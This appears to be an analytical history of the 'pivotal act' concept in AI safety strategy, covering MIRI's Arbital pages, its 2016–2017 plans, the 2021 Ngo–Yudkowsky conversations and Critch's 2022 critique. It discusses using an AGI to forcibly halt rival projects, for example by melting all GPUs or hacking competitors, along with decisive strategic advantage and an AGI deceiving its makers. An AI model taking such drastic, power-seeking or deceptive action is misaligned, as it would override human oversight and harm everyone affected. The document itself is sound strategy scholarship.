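He was addressing people who accepted that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals but doubted that alignment would take much longer, and he admitted that he had trouble imagining their objection. One possible objection is that real rivals would not skip all of the alignment work. A company that sells an AI has to make it do roughly what customers want, so it would do some of that work too, and the difference in development time would be smaller.

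The third page, Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016), last edited in March 2016, concerns what people would do after a success. Yudkowsky wrote that one reason to want an AI that no human commands is that it would shorten the time during which its programmers could give in to the temptations of power. Such an AI would follow something like "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, thought as fast and understood themselves. But he thought this kind of AI posed far harder safety problems, so the first AGI should be of a different kind and the temptation would last for a while.

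Yudkowsky warned people who recommend oversight to think hard about moral hazard in the overseers. He suggested that programmers and overseers should both have to agree to a task before the AI carries it out. This had to be true in practice, because the programmers' veto would do little if the overseers needed only a month to rebuild the technology so that it obeyed them alone. However, two groups that each have a veto may do nothing if they disagree, even while a rival is catching up.

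On the fourth page, *Coordinative AI development hypothetical*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) instead imagined an effective world government that monitored every computer, so that rogue AI projects were not a problem. They asked what the ideal course of research would be in that world. They wanted to notice which safety shortcuts people take only because they lack time, and to think about a maximally safe path "without stopping every 30 seconds" to worry about the deadline. Some of the research on that path might turn out to be quick enough for the real world.

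A decade later, MIRI proposed something similar as policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) called for governments to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep using current, safe systems. In its 2017 strategy, MIRI had instead expected people to use an AGI to reach such calm conditions.

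### The 2016 research agenda

MIRI's appeals to donors in the mid-2010s were mainly about building a field, which doesn't require anyone to perform a pivotal act. The *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) post emphasized that MIRI was in a position to "help jump-start research on AI alignment". In September 2016, MIRI (2016) described its more optimistic scenarios, and the first stage was again a research community that understands the problems and agrees on some minimal best practices.

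MIRI's research was shifting toward problems in making a Task AGI safe, a direction Yudkowsky had mentioned in March 2016. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would spend at least a year on a new program, much of it aimed at understanding "task-directed AI". The announcement contrasts task-directed AI with Bostrom's "sovereign AI", much as Yudkowsky contrasted Task AGIs with autonomous ones on Arbital.

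In July 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published the paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on how to keep the behavior of machine learning systems in line with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent and autonomous. Critch criticized pivotal acts in 2022.

The paper does not use the words "pivotal" or "task-directed" and does not refer to Arbital. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky. Its opening example is a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The system's operators would approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely for remedies, but not a plan to spread robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. The example involves no rival project or deadline.

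The paper nonetheless describes an AI much like Arbital's Task AGI. Three of its eight topics are about getting a system to consult people, imitate them, or explain itself to them. The other five are goals about the world rather than about the system's own sensors, "conservative" concepts that leave out strange examples, keeping side effects small, "mild" optimization, and removing the incentive to seize resources or resist shutdown. In the conclusion, Taylor and colleagues wrote that a "conservative, low-impact, mildly-optimizing superintelligent system" would be much easier to use safely than one that maximizes an objective.

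*New paper* (2016), the MIRI post that presented the agenda, describes giving up some autonomy to gain safety as part of the approach. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty might consider cooking the cat. If it can identify ambiguous cases, it asks a person whether cats are food, and if it has a conservative concept of food, it assumes that they aren't.

All eight topics in the May announcement have a counterpart in Arbital's index, and four have exactly the same name, including "Informed oversight" and "Mild optimization". Both texts illustrate conservative concepts with burritos, and the announcement's example of a goal about the outside world, a strawberry, also appears in the index. The paper replaced the burritos with screwdrivers and the strawberry with a sandwich. The order of the two texts is unclear because the index has no dates, but the same small group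 was clearly writing both.

Jessica Taylor, the paper's first author, connected this research to preventing global catastrophe in a talk at the 2016 EA Global conference. In the published version, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), she says she hopes that task-directed AI, though less ambitious than an AI that learns human values, is "still sufficient to prevent global catastrophic risks". Once people have averted the immediate risks, they can build more ambitious systems "under reduced time pressure". Taylor doesn't use the word "pivotal", but this is the same idea.

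Taylor's examples of tasks, however, were "build a million houses" and "cure cancer". Yudkowsky lists curing cancer among events that are not pivotal, and building a million houses would hardly qualify either. The mismatch may mean little, because she was explaining to a general audience what a task is. Still, anyone who had adopted Yudkowsky's test along with his type of AI would have needed a different example, with an explanation of how the task prevents the catastrophe.

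Taylor also assumed that future AI will resemble current machine learning, that AGI will arrive within roughly a couple of decades, and that building a task-directed AGI is a good idea. She wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true. As late as 2017, Soares said in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, that the institute wanted people to know how to point advanced AI in useful directions by the time it exists. That aim is compatible with a pivotal act but doesn't require one.

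### The acute risk period

Before 2021, MIRI's fullest public account of its strategy was a section of a December 2017 fundraising post. MIRI (2017) worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step for the most likely way to get there, until it reached things people could do immediately. This produced a list of eight conditions, each depending on the next.

The central condition is an end to the "acute risk period", when one careless or hostile project could destroy the world with advanced AI. MIRI expected that, as long as this period lasted, people would have to make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure and would make them catastrophically badly. MIRI thought that ending it would take a "risk-mitigating technology", most likely developed by using "task-directed AGI systems" to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The builders should therefore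 aim for a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the abilities needed to end the period.

The 2017 list doesn't use the word "pivotal", but ending the acute risk period is equivalent. It closely matches the event on Yudkowsky's original list in which someone prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. The 2017 list also explains why a temporary halt would improve anyone's chances, which the card game on the original page did not. People are supposed to use the period after the halt to develop better judgment and solve "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems".

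Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's organizational plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that it was what MIRI's staff would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". MIRI's (2017) newsletter summary of the post likewise calls it the most likely sequence of events that could lead to good outcomes. MIRI's part was the last condition on the list, helping developers choose approaches to AGI that people can understand and align. The institute expected to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, very little for an organization that meant to build AGI itself.

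MIRI's claim was conditional on a good outcome, so it does not imply that MIRI thought the plan was likely to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the future has a 10% chance of going well, including a 6% chance that it goes well and a careful project ends the acute risk period. The plan is then the most likely path to a good outcome, at 60%, but has only a 6% chance of happening. MIRI added in a footnote that other paths were less probable but that the global community should still put some resources into them.

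Other readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean a *minimally aligned* one, and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for careful work. Bensinger replied that developers should both limit the system's abilities and work carefully, because each additional ability they have to align is another point of failure. A commenter asked whether people could run a system with a known flaw at a scale too small for the flaw to appear. Bensinger thought a project that relied on this for its first AGI would be in a really bad state, and that the design should fail safely even if the AI turned out much stronger than its builders expected.

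MIRI promised to publish more about what makes a project "operationally adequate", its term for one fit to build such an AGI. The 2017 list requires security, secrecy about research, enough resources, a priority on alignment, trustworthy command, and a commitment to the common good. Bensinger wrote that, for trustworthy command, everyone in the command structure should understand how dangerous alignment is, and non-technical leaders should not object if the technical leaders have to delete the code or abort the project. A commitment to the common good, he wrote, includes enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

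The promised account did not appear for years. MIRI's November 2018 update on research directions covers the organization's own plans and its "deconfusion" research, which meant making confusing problems clear enough to think about. Like Arbital, it treats losing the cosmic endowment as a tragedy, but it doesn't develop the eight conditions, and one reader who had hoped for more on strategy complained that it was about other things. Yudkowsky reportedly wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017, but it wasn't published until 2022. It may show how MIRI's staff were thinking when they wrote the list, but the public can't have learned any vocabulary from it before the November 2021 rewrite.

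Bensinger said the delay arose because some of these topics were "reasonably sensitive" and MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI also adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy for much of its research in 2018.

### What each step requires

Read forward from the present, the 2017 list describes a path with seven steps. Each needs at least one premise that people could dispute.

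| Step | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Developers choose approaches to AGI that they can understand | People can recognize such approaches early, because most others would take years to align afterwards |
| An operationally adequate project leads the field | Its lead is longer than the extra time alignment takes |
| The project builds an aligned AGI with only the necessary abilities | Each added ability makes alignment harder |
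| The AGI does a few technical tasks that yield a risk-mitigating technology | A few tasks are enough, and no other suitable technology comes first |
| The project ends the acute risk period | The technology works against every dangerous project, and its owners don't abuse it |
| Humanity has a stable period | The calm lasts, and people use it to learn |
| Humanity brings about a good long-run future | Unhurried people choose much better than hurried ones |

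The Arbital page on development time bears most directly on the plan's second premise. Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that both projects have the same ideas, so a project that keeps its discoveries to itself may need a smaller head start. This is presumably one reason secrecy is among the criteria for an adequate project. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the project is careful. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the criteria.

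The fifth step is the least developed, since the list mentions "a number of plausible future technologies" without naming one. A reader asked what they were and guessed brain emulation and enhanced intelligence. Yudkowsky had been more specific on Arbital, where he imagined AIs shutting down rival projects with nanotechnology or uploaded researchers. Without an example, readers can't judge whether a few technical tasks would be enough, which the fourth step also depends on.

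The same step depends on the owners' restraint. Arbital addresses this problem by requiring that programmers and overseers both agree. MIRI's 2017 criteria rely more on the character of the people in command. Their only explicit safeguard protects the technical leaders' power to stop the project, but gives no one outside the project a veto over what it does with the finished AGI. This safeguard is weaker than Arbital's, although the two are compatible.

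### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain such a lead depends largely on how fast the takeoff is.

MIRI's "technological edge" is much smaller than Bostrom's advantage. A project has it when its lead is long enough to spend substantial time on safety measures. Such a project might have no power over anyone, but it would need far more power three steps later, when it ends the acute risk period. A technology that could stop every government and company from building dangerous AI would give its owners something close to Bostrom's advantage, at least over AI development.

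The concepts still differ, since Bostrom's describes a position and Yudkowsky's describes an event. A project could hold a decisive advantage for years without doing anything pivotal, though simply holding it might keep rivals from acting. And some events on Yudkowsky's list don't require dominance. A small group that made people much more intelligent and shared the method with everyone could transform the situation while giving up its lead.

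MIRI's description also includes motives, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. A tyrant and a charity could have the same decisive advantage, but an operationally adequate project has to be committed to the common good. The 2017 plan sounds more benign only because it assumes that the right people are ahead. "Pivotal" was originally as neutral about motives as Bostrom's term.

### Did the vocabulary shape the strategy?

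There is good evidence that Arbital influenced one part of MIRI's vocabulary, the term "task-directed". Yudkowsky was writing about Task AGIs on Arbital when MIRI took up the subject, the agenda's eight topics match Arbital pages, and MIRI thanked him and Paul Christiano for "seeding many of the initial ideas". MIRI used the term in its 2016 announcement and again in its 2017 strategy. But the term describes a type of AI, not a pivotal act, and Taylor explained it by referring her audience to Bostrom's book.

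The word "pivotal", by contrast, does not appear in the agenda, its two announcements, Taylor's talk or the 2017 strategy, although Yudkowsky had defined it on Arbital in 2015. The published record shows only that MIRI's staff could explain the whole plan without it. They may have used it in private, particularly since they found their strategy hard to discuss in public, and their later testimony bears on that.

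The 2017 post resembles the Arbital pages more in method than in wording. Starting from a good outcome and working out what would have to lead there is much the same as demanding "a clear path to victory". Someone who had absorbed Yudkowsky's test might well write such a list, but so might anyone who plans backward from a goal. Because Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital pages and worked at MIRI, the similarity could also come from opinions he held before the pages and the post were written. The Arbital pages credit the claim about two stable states to earlier work.

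However, a reader of Bensinger's post observed that MIRI had apparently replaced its one-step plan, "build a Sovereign", with one in which a task-directed AGI comes first, and wondered whether a "minimal aligned AGI" added a third stage. It probably doesn't, since the term in the 2017 list seems to describe the same task-directed AGI by how much it can do. The reader also complained, as Wei Dai had before, that MIRI had never explained why it changed its one-step plan.

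If that history is right, Yudkowsky's pages on Task AGIs and pivotal events date from about the time MIRI changed its mind, and they either helped cause the change or recorded it. The page on moral hazard also gives a reason for the change. In it, Yudkowsky mentions in passing that he ruled out a self-directed first AGI because of the "far more difficult safety issues".

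## Why was the definition changed in November 2021?

By the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI used "pivotal act" only for something that would save the world. The definition on the Arbital page still included events that would end it. Few people had reason to notice the difference until November, when MIRI published conversations that used the term and readers began to argue about what it covered. On 16 November Bensinger rewrote the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement.

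### The conversations

MIRI had opened several Discord channels for arguing with researchers from other organizations about how hard alignment would be. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an index of the series, lists Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Paul Christiano among the participants. Yudkowsky's first opponent was Richard Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time MIRI compiled the series. Soares moderated.

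Yudkowsky wrote a preface for the first transcript on 6 November, and the transcript came out by 16 November. MIRI released the last ones on 28 February 2022 (MIRI, 2022). It posted them on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum and its own blog, and also offered them as audio. They probably reached far more people than Arbital had.

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their discussion on 5 September. Ngo said he was fairly optimistic because AIs would at some point do most of the work, and asked what types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind to align. Yudkowsky replied that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroyed the world. After that, too many groups would have it, so humanity would survive only if somebody used an AGI during this period to prevent the destruction.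 He thought this would take an AGI because he knew of nothing people could already do that would prevent it. He therefore wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned use of an AGI that was still powerful enough to "flip the gameboard".

This is Arbital's minimality principle, with a range of dates in place of "six months later". Yudkowsky called the feat a "pivotal act" without defining the term. A newcomer could gather that it meant stopping other people's AGIs, but not for how long.

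Ngo suggested the pivotal act "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could align an AI well enough for this would do better to perform some other pivotal act first. He said that an AI that designs nanotechnology would be lethally dangerous, but that one that solves alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. On Arbital he had counted uploading fifty fast researchers as pivotal, and they too would make progress faster than ordinary humans. But there the AI only has to copy brains, and the uploaded people do the research.

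Ngo thought it might be safer for an AI to solve intellectual problems than to pursue outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. He expected the first workable alignment method to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about unnecessary topics close to dangerous ones, and 2% having it think about a dangerous topic without producing a strategy that kills everyone.

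They also returned to the problem of Alice's oracle. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little, and that if someone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a problem in number theory. In that case, an AI that had memorized a vast number of shallow proof patterns might be enough to save the world. He didn't think "help us solve alignment" had much in common with this task. So the problem remained as he had left it on Arbital, where the machine might be buildable but there was no known theorem whose proof would make a pivotal act possible.

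When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again, they discussed whether governments could remove the danger without an AGI. Ngo thought the United States and China could put a lot of pressure on other countries, as they do to control nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky pointed out that uranium and centrifuges are hard to get, and that bombs don't produce more and more wealth until they reach an unmarked point and ignite the atmosphere. AI systems also need less computing power over time. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that efficiency had improved 44-fold over seven years. At that rate, a system that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 23 in seven years.

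Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for those seven years if they controlled all the chips for training AI, and if AGI were as easy to manage as a bomb, with clearly labeled dangers. He did not believe that AGI would be that easy to manage or that the methods of the day would last forever. Soares concluded that one of the two main disagreements was how easy it would be to end the acute risk period, for instance by politics or with unthreatening AI systems alone. Someone who expects politics to be enough sees much less need for a pivotal act by an AGI.

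### Melting all GPUs

Yudkowsky told Ngo that no act powerful enough to qualify was within the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider politically acceptable. He said his example, when he needed one, was to build self-replicating nanosystems that operate in the open air and use them only to melt all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

He meant the example to show how powerful and how politically unacceptable a pivotal act would be, and did not propose to carry it out. If anyone was outraged, he could reply, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." It was not the easiest pivotal act to align, because the machines would have to work all over the real world, which would take "tons and tons of alignment work". He had another act in mind, which he didn't name, that was easier to align but just as far outside the Overton window.

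In the comments on the transcript, Yudkowsky added that the nanomachines would have to avoid bacteria, harm no people or vital infrastructure, search the whole planet and find the GPU farms. He didn't see how anyone in the present world would get into a position to do this, even with the alignment problem solved. He expected that no owner of a big AI laboratory, and none of their governments, would knowingly go along with any pivotal act. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

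A commenter doubted that a small state could protect such a project, since any major government would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team. The commenter had not realized that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act involved a large political problem, and suggested mentioning this more often, for example on the Arbital page, but the rewritten page doesn't mention it.

Others objected on technical grounds that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs. Chip designers could also study which features the nanomachines look for and make an AI chip without them. One reader joked about machines told to destroy anything with more than 10^15 operations per second of computing power, "except humans, of course". These objections weaken the plan but do little to affect its use as an example, since Yudkowsky had already called it unrealistic.

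However, people remembered the melted GPUs and forgot the disclaimer. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses a laboratory that intends "to burn all the world's GPUs" as its main example. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explanation, illustrates the term with an AI that destroys the computing hardware needed for further development. Because Yudkowsky kept his preferred act to himself, critics could discuss only the one he had rejected.

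### The chip factories

Another reader of the transcript suggested the simpler option of launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, began "This is not what I label 'pivotal'" and argued that people would rebuild the factories within a generation and be back where they started, or that better algorithms would make the surviving GPU farms sufficient for AGI.

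The reader was unconvinced, arguing that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The reader also asked whether anything other than solving alignment would count as pivotal. If not, the argument seemed to be that people who can't find a safe solution should consider dangerous ones.

This was a reasonable guess from the transcript. If melting every GPU is pivotal, destroying the factories that make them sounds very similar, and it requires no superintelligence. Another comment, again apparently Yudkowsky's, added the missing condition that the nanomachines must also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until someone chose to resume it, instead of causing a "brief spasmodic costly delay". Without this condition,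 the factories would remain and their owners could make more GPUs, so the short version of the example leaves out what made it pivotal.

Bensinger answered the reader by quoting the Arbital page at length, but the old definition didn't explain well what the term meant in the conversation the reader was asking about. Bensinger noted that in conversations he had seen, people usually used the term to mean acts that would end the acute risk period.

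### Bensinger's reasons

He wanted the change mainly because, in his words, "destroying the world seems drastically easier to me" than saving it. He would give very different answers to "What's the easiest pivotal act?" depending on whether destruction counted. Under the 2015 definition, the literal answer might be to build a superintelligence carelessly, which is what the person asking wants to prevent.

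Bensinger knew of no short, unambiguous term for the good kind of pivotal act. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement", but few people used it, and Bensinger thought that keeping "pivotal" for both good and bad acts made them feel too similar. When he talked about what the first AGI company should look for, for example, he meant only ways to save the world, and he rarely needed a word that also covered destroying it.

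He did see one use for the broader idea. An AI capable of saving the world is also capable of ending it, so a term for AIs that could do either is useful. But he thought "AGI" or Yudkowsky's "advanced agent" would be enough. The argument is convincing for someone who shares his view that AGI brings both abilities at once, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually might still want a separate word.

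### The old wording and the new

Bensinger checked with Yudkowsky, made the edit, and added a note to his comment telling readers that it quoted the old definition. The table shows the main changes.

| Part of the page | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the definition | "pivotal" events | "pivotal acts" |
| Name of the field | value alignment theory | AI alignment theory |
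| The billion-year test | "a large difference" | "a large positive difference" |
| Ways to qualify | settle a win or loss, drastically change the odds of either, or change the conditions that later decide | settle a win or drastically increase its odds |
| Term for disasters | the same as for good events | existential catastrophes |
| Term for both kinds | pivotal events | astronomically significant events, or "a-events" |
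| What an advanced agent can cause | a pivotal event, "positive or negative" | an astronomically significant event, "positive or negative" |
| Main examples | one list of six | two existential catastrophes and four potential pivotal acts |

The terms "pivotal event" and "pivotal catastrophe" are now deprecated on Arbital. The reason given there is that alignment researchers kept needing a clear way to talk about "winning" actions and their distinctive features. The five non-pivotal events are now labeled "non-astronomically-significant" and the two borderline cases "borderline-astronomically-significant", but the entries themselves are the same.

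Besides separating good from bad, the revision changed "pivotal event" to "pivotal act", and an act needs somebody to perform it. A lucky discovery that made a good future almost certain would have been a pivotal event under the 2015 definition, but it is not obviously a pivotal act. The new text is inconsistent about this. It defines pivotal acts as actions in its first sentence and as "good events" three paragraphs later.

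The list of good examples also gained an entry, "a limited Task AGI that can:", which introduces uploading people, preventing hostile superintelligences and deploying nanotechnology. The old list included these results regardless of who or what achieved them. Only enhancing human intelligence is still listed without an AI. The change fits what MIRI expected, but the list now consists mostly of things for an AI to do. This may be why *What are "pivotal acts"?* attributes to Yudkowsky the requirement that a pivotal act involve powerful AI. The definition has no such requirement, and enhancing human intelligence would qualify.

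The edit solved Bensinger's problem, but the rewritten page doesn't clearly answer the reader's question about whether a ten-year delay counts. Its list still includes preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", without a minimum length or any condition about what people do with the time. The comment about suspending AGI development until someone chooses to resume it would have helped, but nobody added it to the page.

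### How people learned the term

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the LessWrong user Raemon recalled that he only started hearing people discuss the term in 2020, five years after Yudkowsky wrote it up. The term spread quickly after MIRI released the 2021 conversations, which would explain his impression that few people had read the Arbital page.

This is one person's memory, but other evidence supports it. MIRI's published strategy documents from 2016 and 2017 don't use the word "pivotal". In September 2021, Ngo used "pivotal act" within minutes after Yudkowsky mentioned it, without asking what it meant, so he had presumably seen it before. The term seems to have circulated among people who talked to MIRI's researchers, then reached everyone else through the transcripts.

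Issa Rice's wiki is an example of learning the term from context. Its short page on pivotal acts includes a note to find out whether the term applies only to "good" actors or also covers destroying the world. The first sentence of the rewritten Arbital page would have answered this question. The wiki's examples, melting GPUs and Ngo's proposal about alignment research, come from the 2021 conversation rather than from the Arbital page, and Yudkowsky had argued against using either one.

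He had expected some trouble of this kind. In his preface to the first transcript, he wrote that summaries were probably a major way for such a long dialogue to spread. He asked people summarizing it to report that he had sketched a certain hypothetical in a certain conversation, rather than say what his "main" idea was. He put the request at the top because earlier ones, placed within the dialogue, hadn't worked.

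Raemon wrote that Yudkowsky had written up "Pivotal Act" in 2015, but then quoted the definition with "positive" in it, which dates from November 2021. He did not mention the change. His point about stretching the term still holds, since both versions guard against this, but the precise meaning he was defending was about a year old at most.

### Did guarding the term work?

People came to use the term differently from its original definition in two ways. People in and around MIRI narrowed it to good acts, and Bensinger's edit updated the page to match. Others widened it to include delays of a few years, attacks on a laboratory, or almost any drastic action by an AI. Yudkowsky's warnings were against widening, so the narrowing did not undermine their purpose. Still, the people who knew the page best had let everyday use change the meaning of a term that was meant to stay fixed.

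The guard had some effect when somebody enforced it in person. After Bensinger quoted the page, the reader who had called a ten-year delay pivotal conceded that destroying the factories would be only "borderline" under the definition. Raemon's talks with people who called delays pivotal had a similar effect. But someone had to step in each time, because few people read the page. Two years after the rewrite, Mayer (2023) wrote in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people still took the term to mean a dystopian version of using AGI to take over the world.

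Reading the page didn't always help either. One person who followed Raemon's advice gave up partway through, annoyed that it introduced two synonyms, a contrasting term, a term for both kinds with its own abbreviation, and two deprecated terms before explaining anything. The opening paragraphs do contain nine names for three things. The reader was also "like 95% sure" that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage had supposedly shifted were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office, and felt that the page was an attempt to control how its readers thought.

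Raemon replied that this was an overreaction. He wrote that Arbital had always been half-finished, and that Yudkowsky had been more or less privately writing the background reading for a community he wanted to build. He also found it strange to refuse to learn what Yudkowsky meant by a term that people were discussing only because he had started using it. But most of what annoyed the reader came from the 2021 edit. Bensinger had added the deprecated terms and the sentence about researchers' usage to keep readers from confusing the old meaning with the new one, and these additions got in the way of newcomers who knew neither.

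The commenters who proposed less ordinary names, such as "gigayear benefit", were trying to make the guard unnecessary. The one who suggested that name also proposed using an obviously temporary word such as "foo" until the definition was settled, then forming the permanent name from the definition. People would publish a statement of what the term means and attach a ready-made footnote whenever they used it. The name might be shortened to "gigyben", and this would protect it because the word would mean nothing to outsiders. The commenter admitted that "gigyben" sounded like a children's superhero and didn't want to rename pivotal acts so late.

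Another commenter preferred acronyms because, unlike "pivotal" and "act", an acronym such as "CIA" means nothing to people until they learn what it stands for. Raemon disagreed because he already had trouble telling organizations with similar acronyms apart. He liked "gigayear impact" better, but expected people to misuse odd jargon too, to sound clever, though they would have a harder time denying it.

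The rewrite's term "astronomically significant event" is long, descriptive and hard to use by accident, as the commenters wanted. Nobody took it up in the 2022 discussion, and one critic who wanted a broader word than "pivotal acts" used "pivotal events", which the page had deprecated. This is an imperfect test of the commenters' proposals, because Bensinger had already said that he rarely needed a word for both kinds. Still, a dull name protects a concept partly by making people less likely to talk about it. "Pivotal act" was easy to say and easy to misunderstand, and "gigyben" seems very unlikely to have spread as far.

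## Does the 2022 criticism of pivotal acts apply to what the Arbital pages said?

Most people learned the term from conversation, and its critics in 2022 argued mainly against the version they had heard. Andrew Critch had heard from dozens of people that the first project to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He published two posts that year arguing that the case for this plan was flawed and that the plan would harm any institution that adopted it. He did not discuss Arbital's definition in either post. Under that definition, shutting down rivals is only one of several possible pivotal acts.

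### Critch's case against stopping rivals by force

Critch used "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A project might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly harming anyone. It might flood the media with generated campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to stop "or else".

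Critch predicted that a group with such a plan would suffer long before it had AGI. It would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the group grew, its members would know each other less well, and a new employee who disagreed with the plan might look like a future traitor. If the group obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

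Other companies would react too. People change jobs, so these companies would hear about the plan and fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. They would hurry and take more risks. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive might not feel safe either, because employees willing to attack other companies for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their own company.

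These are predictions about how people would behave, and Critch gave no example of an institution that had tried the plan. He was relieved that the successful AI companies he talked to were not convinced by it. The predictions are still plausible, especially the one about rivals, since a company that expects an attack has a reason to finish first.

Critch also disputed the reasoning behind the plan. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The plan's supporters concluded that the first group to build a safe AGI should destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch replied that the world could stop the other projects without leaving the job to one company. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential, neutral people who had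 not believed in them, and those people can help bring about regulation.

Critch wanted humanity to have some way to disable hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built one unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers preparing to use such weapons, partly because an AGI that recommends an attack might be deceiving its makers.

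He was right that "someone must stop the other projects" doesn't tell us who should. But his alternative works only if outsiders are convinced early enough and can enforce what they decide, which Yudkowsky had doubted in his conversations with Ngo. One commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability, where having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no special technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both.

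### Which of Arbital's examples the criticism reaches

Critch objected that the plan uses force against other projects and that a single group carries it out. The table shows whether each objection applies to the examples on Arbital.

| Example | Does it use force against other projects? | Must a single group do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human intelligence | No | No, many laboratories could contribute |
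| A Task AGI that uploads people and runs them fast | No | Yes, as Yudkowsky describes it |
| A Task AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences | Yes, unless the other projects agree to stop | No, several governments could control it together |
| Nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the above | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |
| World government that monitors dangerous technologies (borderline) | Yes, by law | No |
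| Gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of 120 (borderline) | No | No |

Only preventing hostile superintelligences closely resembles the plan Critch attacked, and even there, Yudkowsky's preferred version is temporary and causes only acceptable collateral damage. So someone could accept everything in Critch's first post and still work on a pivotal act, such as enhancing human intelligence.

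His worry about intentions applies more widely than his worry about force does. The fifty uploaded researchers in Yudkowsky's example would attack nobody, but they would do about 190 years of work in a week. A rival who learned of the plan would have good reason to hurry, because after that week the project might be able to do almost anything. A group that published a method for enhancing intelligence would frighten people much less, since everyone could use it.

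Arbital defines an event as pivotal by the difference it makes in a billion years, not by the effects of preparing for it. An act can therefore be pivotal even if attempting it lowers the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of a win, and that a project then begins preparing a pivotal act that has a 5% chance of succeeding and would guarantee the win. If rivals hear about the project and hurry, the chance of a win in the other 95% of cases might fall to 14%. The overall chance would then be about 18%, which is lower than before the project began. Critch's objection is to the attempt, and Arbital's definition doesn't address whether anyone should make it.

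One reply to Critch's first post proposed a gentler act than melting GPUs. People would use an AGI to emulate their best thinkers, then run thousands of fast copies to monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. This adds policing to Yudkowsky's uploading example. Critch would presumably have objected to the policing, since one group would still decide when to interfere with everyone else.

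### Pivotal processes

Critch agreed that humanity needs a large change of direction. In his second post he treated a pivotal act as a single world-changing act by one person, institution or AI. He proposed that people aim for a pivotal *outcome* through a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do a part.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the result would be pivotal, because his concern was how people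 would get there.

He thought the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece. It would also cause less alarm, and nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains". He admitted that it would involve very difficult coordination problems and did not claim that humanity would solve them.

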